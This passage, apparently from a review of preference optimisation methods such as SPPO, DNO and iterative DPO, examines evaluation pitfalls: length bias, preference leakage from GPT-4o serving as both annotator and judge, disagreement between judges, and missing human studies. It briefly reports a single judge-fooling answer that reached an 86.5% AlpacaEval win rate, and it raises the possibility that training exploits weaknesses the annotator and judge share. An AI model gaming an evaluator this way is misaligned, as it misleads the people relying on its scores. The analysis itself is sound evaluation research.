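Ordinary iterative DPO made responses about four times as long, so large increases in length are not unique to Nash methods. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in some of these responses. The length penalty kept the average response length close to GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049 characters. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.0 points but lowered the raw win rate by 7.3 points. The model also scored higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with the penalty.

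Liu's final LC win rate of 50.5% is higher than SPPO's 28.5% on Mistral, the 33% from DNO's largest run and the 47.9% from DENPO's best setting on Llama-3, so a high score doesn't require a game formulation. But we can't rank the methods by these numbers, because the starting models, annotators and data differ. Liu's reward model was much larger than PairRM, and its developers trained it on rankings by GPT-4, which belongs to the same model family as the benchmark's judge.

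The later rounds look less impressive on Arena-Hard. From the first-round DPO model to the final length-penalized model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 20.9 points, but the Arena-Hard score fell by 1.4. The later rounds may have helped only with ordinary instructions, or part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect preferences specific to that benchmark.

### When the judge also supplied the training data

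A judge can share preferences other than length with the training data. In their main experiments, Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as teacher, annotator, judge and one of two opponents. GPT-4o's response was the winner in 23% to 67% of the selected pairs in each round. Training could therefore make a model sound more like GPT-4o, and language-model judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own.

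Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) on this problem, known as preference leakage. Li's group found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. Tsai and colleagues caution that these figures come from other settings, so a reader can't subtract them from DNO's scores.

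The runs with an open-weight annotator don't show how much leakage contributed. Llama gained less in those runs, which could be because the new annotator was less accurate or because the judge favored the model trained on GPT-4o's ratings.

Leakage distorts comparisons most when only one method learned from the judge's responses or ratings, as in DNO against SPPO. It should largely cancel out when both methods use the same annotator and the same outside responses, as in SPPO's comparison with its own DPO and IPO baselines. It may not cancel out completely in the DNO ablations, because the variants use GPT-4o's responses to different extents.

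Changing the judge can alter the size of a gap without reversing it. Dubois and colleagues tested five models with three judges, and the ranking stayed the same. But Claude's lead over Mistral Large was 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 15.1 with Claude 3 Opus and 2.0 with Mistral Large. A method's lead of a few points under one judge could easily disappear under another.

High scores are also weak evidence of quality in absolute terms. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, who wrote a single answer designed to fool the judge and submitted it for every instruction. It reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, far above any Nash method. Length control therefore offers little protection against other weaknesses in the judge, though this result doesn't show that DNO or SPPO learned to exploit the benchmark.

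This problem affects comparisons between two losses less when both use the same data and annotator, because neither model was designed to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It can still affect them, since a loss that optimizes harder for the annotator's preferences may also exploit weaknesses that the annotator and judge share.

### Human evaluation

The main experiments with SPPO and the re-implemented DNO did not use human raters to test whether the score differences matter to users. Wu and colleagues describe human evaluation as the benchmark for quality and accuracy, but use GPT-4 as the judge because human studies are hard to scale and reproduce. Tsai and colleagues list the lack of a human-preference study as a limitation, as do Liu and colleagues for length-penalized DPO.

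The most useful study would ask people to compare responses from SPPO and iterative DPO without telling them which model wrote which. AlpacaEval scores give a rough idea of how many judgements it would need. If the Bradley-Terry model held and people agreed with the length-controlled scores, SPPO would beat the DPO model trained by the same team about 58% of the time and Snorkel's DPO model about 53% of the time. For the expected result to lie two standard errors above 50%, the first comparison would need about 150 independent judgements and the second about 1,400.

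Human judges alone would not remove the length problem. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because they found that people had similar biases. A study comparing SPPO with Snorkel's model should therefore also report results for pairs in which the two responses have similar lengths, because SPPO's shorter responses could otherwise put it at a disadvantage whatever their content.
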